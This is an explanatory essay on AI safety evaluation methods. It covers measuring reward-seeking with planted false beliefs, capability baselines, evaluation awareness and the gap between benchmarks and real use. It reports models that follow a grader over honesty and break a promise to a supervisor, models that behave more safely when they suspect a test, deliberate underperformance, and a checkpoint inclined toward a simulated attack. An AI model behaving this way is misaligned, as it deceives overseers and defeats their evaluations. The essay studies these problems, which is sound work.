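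An evaluator who tests the same model under two conditions does not have to adjust for differences between models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applies this design to reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may become reward-seeking, meaning that it does whatever it believes the grader rewards. This is otherwise hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

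To separate them, the researchers gave a model false beliefs in which the grader and someone else wanted different things. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well. The measure is

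gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them.

Suppose the two rates are 70% and 40% (invented figures), a gap of 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A habit of using double quotes or skill at programming would raise both rates, so its effect would largely cancel out of the gap.

The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others probably agreed. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

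The researchers checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. These versions amount to reference treatments. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

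They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

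The effect extended to honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish the work without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
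| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both altered copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the original, which had not been given the documents. The researchers suspect this happened because documents about honesty made honesty more prominent. If they had compared only one altered copy with the original, they could have mistaken this side effect for a response to the grader. Comparing the two altered copies with each other largely removes the side effect.

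### Did later checkpoints just use the beliefs better?

General skill cancels out of the gap, but skill at using the new beliefs does not. A model has to remember what the grader wants and apply it while writing code. As a rough approximation,

gap = use of the beliefs × preference for the grader.

In an invented example, a checkpoint applies the beliefs in 20% of its answers and favours the grader by 50 points in those answers, so its gap is 10 points. A later checkpoint with the same preference that applies the beliefs in 60% of its answers would have a gap of 30 points. Growth in the gap could therefore come from greater competence, just as a rise in completed harmful tasks can.

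Højmark and colleagues regard the small changes in the other gaps as evidence that training did not simply change how the model responds to beliefs about authorities. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with no preference between users and leadership will show no gap between them, however well it uses its beliefs. The comparison would be informative only for a pair of authorities where the early checkpoint already had a clear preference.

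The direct test of memory is better evidence. When asked what the grader preferred, all four checkpoints answered almost perfectly, and their answers about the other parties did not steadily improve. But it is easier to recall a fact when asked about it than to remember it unprompted in the middle of a programming task. On the ten sets of tasks involving ethical conflicts, the early checkpoint mentioned the beliefs in about 1% of its longest pieces of reasoning, and the late one in about 11%. Later checkpoints also made fewer mistakes about who wanted what. On one set of tasks, the share of mentions that were correct rose from 63% to 94%.

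The researchers tried to remove this difference by keeping only responses whose reasoning stated at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap in the grader's favour still grew, with at least 99.7% probability for each of the three opposing parties. However, this filter selects on a post-treatment variable, because the training under study changed how often responses passed it. On each of those ten sets of tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses passed, and on several none did. The few that passed may have come from occasions when the model was already reasoning about its grader. They may therefore not be comparable with the late checkpoint's more ordinary responses, and the resulting bias could go in either direction.

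The filter also lets through responses that mention only one of the two preferences. In one published example, the late checkpoint's response mentions that the grader wants single quotes but not that leadership wants double quotes, and then uses single quotes. This might reflect a preference for the grader, or the model might have recalled the grader's wishes more easily.

The late checkpoint clearly responds to what it believes the grader wants, since the difference between 87% and 9% in two copies of the same model is hard to explain otherwise. It is less certain how much of the growth during training reflects a stronger preference, and the evidence comes from a single training run. If the early checkpoint's preference was already as strong, the late one would have to use its beliefs about the grader roughly five times as effectively to account for the promise-breaking results (78 ÷ 16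 ≈ 4.9). How often it mentioned those beliefs on other tasks rose by more than that, although a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

A matched task could separately measure how well the model uses its beliefs. The researchers could ask each altered copy to write code in the style OpenAI's leadership prefers, without naming the style, and repeat the request for the grader and for users. The model would need to recall and apply the same beliefs, but the instruction would tell it whom to please. If the early and late checkpoints did equally well, better use of the beliefs would be unlikely to explain the growing gap.

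## What would a good capability baseline still miss?

Even a capability baseline that measures competence perfectly could lead an evaluator to the wrong conclusion. Some competence is part of safety, so subtracting all of it from a safety score can hide a real improvement. A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test, which its success on harmless tasks would not reveal. A score free of both problems may still predict poorly how the model behaves in real use.

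### When competence is part of safety

A model that doesn't know mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas may recommend the mixture for cleaning a bath. If it learns some chemistry, it will stop recommending it. Its propensities are the same, but its users are safer. An evaluator who adjusted the safety score for general knowledge would attribute this improvement to capability and subtract it from the score.

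Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) support this objection in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They recommend treating several ordinary machine learning failures as safety concerns, including the drop in performance on data unlike the training data. A self-driving car that handles an unfamiliar junction badly is dangerous whatever its designers intended. But competence can also make a model more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that an evaluator may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, despite its greater knowledge and coherence, because it could produce a weapon design that GPT-2 could not.

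In the sum ΔS = P + C, the competence part, C, therefore combines abilities with opposite effects. Skill at carrying out harmful tasks lowers the safety score, and skill at recognising harm raises it. Suppose a model recognises a share k of harmful tasks as harmful and attempts a share w of those anyway. If it attempts all the tasks it fails to recognise, its attempt rate is

a = (1 − k) + k × w.

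In an invented example with k = 0.6 and w = 0.1, the model attempts 0.40 + 0.06 = 46% of harmful tasks. If training raises k to 0.9, it attempts 0.10 + 0.09 = 19%. The model is still as willing to do what it knows to be harmful, but it attempts less than half as many harmful tasks.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

Whether to subtract the gain in recognition depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

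| Claim | What to adjust for |
|---|---|
| This model, as it is now, will cause less harm | Nothing |
| This model will still cause less harm once it is better at carrying out tasks | Skill at carrying out tasks |
| This model is less willing to do what it recognises as harmful | Skill at carrying out tasks and at recognising harm |

For the first claim, the evaluator can count the harmful tasks the model completes, whatever the reason for each failure. For the second, the evaluator can compare performance on the harmful tasks with performance on matched benign tasks. The benign tasks involve similar steps but don't require the model to recognise harm, so the comparison removes the effect of skill at the steps while still showing any improvement in recognising harm.

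The third claim also requires a measure of recognition. An evaluator could ask the model in a separate conversation whether each task is harmful, and count attempts only on the tasks it identified as harmful. When comparing a model before and after training, the evaluator should keep only the tasks it identified both times. In *PropensityBench*, models almost always recognised that a tool was forbidden, so k was close to 1 and their use of the tool depended mostly on w.

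A general capability composite is not a good baseline for any of these claims, because it mixes knowledge that helps a model recognise harm with skills that help it do harm. Adjusting for the composite removes an unknown amount of each.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a drop in a score that lost ability does not easily explain. They tested 49 models in short conversations with a simulated user who needed emotional support. A language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including restraint in giving advice. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, restraint fell by 2.44 points, while the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32. When told to listen and not to solve the problem, GPT-5 scored 3.46 points higher on restraint, which put it above GPT-4.1's usual level.

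GPT-5 could therefore hold back, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the ability was suppressed rather than lost. However, the instruction also told GPT-5 which behaviour was wanted, so the experiment did not test the further ability to judge, without a hint, when someone would rather not have advice. The ratings are also uncertain, since they agreed only weakly with human ratings in a separate set of conversations (a correlation of about 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure that allows for tied ratings).

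### How well models recognise tests

General benchmarks don't measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that gains this ability may behave differently in tests while its scores for knowledge and mathematics hardly change.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models which of 746 transcripts of conversations and agent work came from tests. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. The models may have judged partly by writing style. All of them tended to rate transcripts with Claude's responses as more like real use, and which model had written the responses explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of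 real use.

Studies differ on how closely recognition follows model size. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 37 open models a similar test on 500 chats. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07, while training to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family of models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that awareness rose with size along a regular curve in 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

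These results may not conflict, because Chaudhary and colleagues measured the models' internal activity, while Nayan and colleagues asked the models for an answer. When Nayan and colleagues measured both, the two measures were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.11). The models also seem to have been recognising, in large part, the format of a test. The best score fell to 0.622 on a set of prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose.

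Awareness of being tested can also rise in a model that is not its developer's most capable. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though it is less capable than the company's recent Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5 also did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. An evaluator could not tell from a general capability score how much of that improvement depends on the extra awareness.

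The open OLMo models make it easier to study how awareness develops. OLMo 3.1 had the same training data as OLMo 3 but about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentions possible testing roughly twice as often. In *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured the rate of such mentions at saved stages of training, using 444 harmful prompts and eight responses to each. The rate was only about 1.2% at the end of the initial training on text. It later rose by about half, on average, during reinforcement learning. The same training probably also improved the model's reasoning, so awareness was not the only thing that changed.

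### What recognition does to a safety score

Some of the largest effects come from telling a model that it is in a test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 models 313 forbidden requests, each combined with a published jailbreak. In one experiment they began the model's written reasoning with a statement that this was an evaluation. The share of safe responses rose by 33 percentage points on average, and from 9% to 98% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, although three models hardly changed.

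In another experiment, Fan and colleagues gave the models a memory of their five most recent tests. The share of responses in which the models recognised a test in their reasoning rose from about 22% to 55%, and the share of safe responses rose from about 36% to 64%. The memory presumably contained other harmful requests, and these alone might have made the models more careful.

The models' parameters stayed the same in both experiments, so the models learned nothing new between conditions. A baseline taken once for each model could not explain the difference. However, Fan and colleagues did not check whether awareness also changes performance on capability benchmarks.

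Experiments on internal activity suggest the same thing. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. The suppression could have caused some of the misbehaviour by disrupting the model more generally.

When models bring up the possibility of a test unprompted, the effect on the total score can be small. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite an earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of responses. In those responses, they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1.1 points (0.06 × 18). Bharadwaj and Kirk also warn that prompts that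 make models suspicious are often ones they would refuse anyway.

The kind of test a model suspects also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected about 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of the 55 harmful prompts that aroused the most suspicion.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of responses | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
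| A test of ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Differences between prompts may explain part of this pattern. But when Zhuang and Aranguri compared responses prompt by prompt, the model still complied 57% of the time when it suspected a test of ability and 25% when it suspected a test of safety. They also inserted such suspicions into the model's reasoning to test for a causal effect, but the paper's statements about its direction contradict each other.

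Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they think nothing real is at stake. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with several different introductions. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real, so the models were not simply behaving better under observation.

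Nayan and colleagues also found that the models best at recognising tests changed their behaviour least when a harmful request was framed differently (a correlation of −0.79). Adjusting for model size barely changed the correlation, which became −0.77. Size is only a rough measure of capability, but the result suggests that adjusting for general ability may leave much of the effect of test awareness.

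Even a matched benign task would miss a change in how often the model recognises tests. Suppose a model attempts 5% of harmful tasks when it recognises a test and 40% when it does not (invented figures). If it recognises half the tests, it attempts 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5% of the harmful tasks. If a new version recognises 90% of them, it attempts 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. Its success on the harmless tasks stays the same, so the evaluator would rule out lost competence and conclude that the model had become more selective. The new version would still attempt 40% of harmful tasks in real use, provided it never mistakes real use for a test.

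Evaluators often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but the lack of such signs is only weak evidence that it doesn't know. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could tell tests from real conversations using the internal activity of all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions tests in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak test, but the report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Frequent mentions are also a problem. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a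 leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Li and colleagues note that models may also deliberately underperform on capability tests, and so perhaps on the baseline itself. A rat in an open field has no reason to do this.

### From the test to real use

Removing every effect of competence and awareness from a safety questionnaire would make it a better measure of how a model answers questions about what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these answers are still a poor guide to what an agent does. Psychologists face the same problem with personality questionnaires, since a test of extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also behave more sociably.

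They argue that a questionnaire can measure an agent's safety only if two assumptions hold. A language model's answers must match the behaviour of an agent built on that model, and behaviour in the situations tested must carry over to others. They concentrate on the first assumption and illustrate it with a model that learns it will be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads a few paragraphs saying that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would.

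An agent at work might receive the same news in an email about a software update, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files. Nobody would ask it about copying, so it would have to notice the email, work out what it meant, think of copying itself and find a way to do it with its tools. Each step might fail or lead somewhere else, and the agent's surroundings would respond to its actions. The questionnaire also depends on the model being both able and inclined to predict its own behaviour accurately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question still open.

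Tests of agents avoid some of these problems but may not resemble real use closely enough. Developers often use automated audits, in which one language model simulates the users and surroundings of another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study in which audits seemed less realistic than matching records of real use in 95% of comparisons. The paper's method of revising the auditor's messages made audits more realistic and reduced mentions of testing. It also drew out less concerning behaviour than an alternative that used as much compute. This may be because the older audits provoked behaviour that would be rare in real use, or because the revised ones put less pressure on the model.

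Telling a model that it is in real use does not solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested.

A competent model can also pass because the tests cover the wrong behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in a version of a model saved during training. That version was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The evaluations did not include such a scenario, and measuring the model's competence better would not have added one.

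### What safety benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that researchers already know about, usually with prompts written in advance. A model can do well on all 170 and still fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

The scores also leave out much of what determines risk. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score, for example, may not halve the harm to people.

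They suggest one improvement, which is to allow for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

The table applies this to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The shares of real requests come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. (The paper's own results for the last two rows do not follow from its formula, so the table gives recalculated ones.)

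| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but by this estimate it would answer about six times as many sexual requests. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as benchmark prompts, which is doubtful for the reasons above.

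The table still counts answers rather than harm. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out, harm depends on what happens after a model produces its output. One answer to a person at risk of suicide could matter more than thousands of explicit stories. Removing the confound does not settle what the score means, just as it does not settle what a rat's floating means. To find out how refusals relate to harm, evaluators need evidence from outside the benchmark, such as records of incidents in real use.
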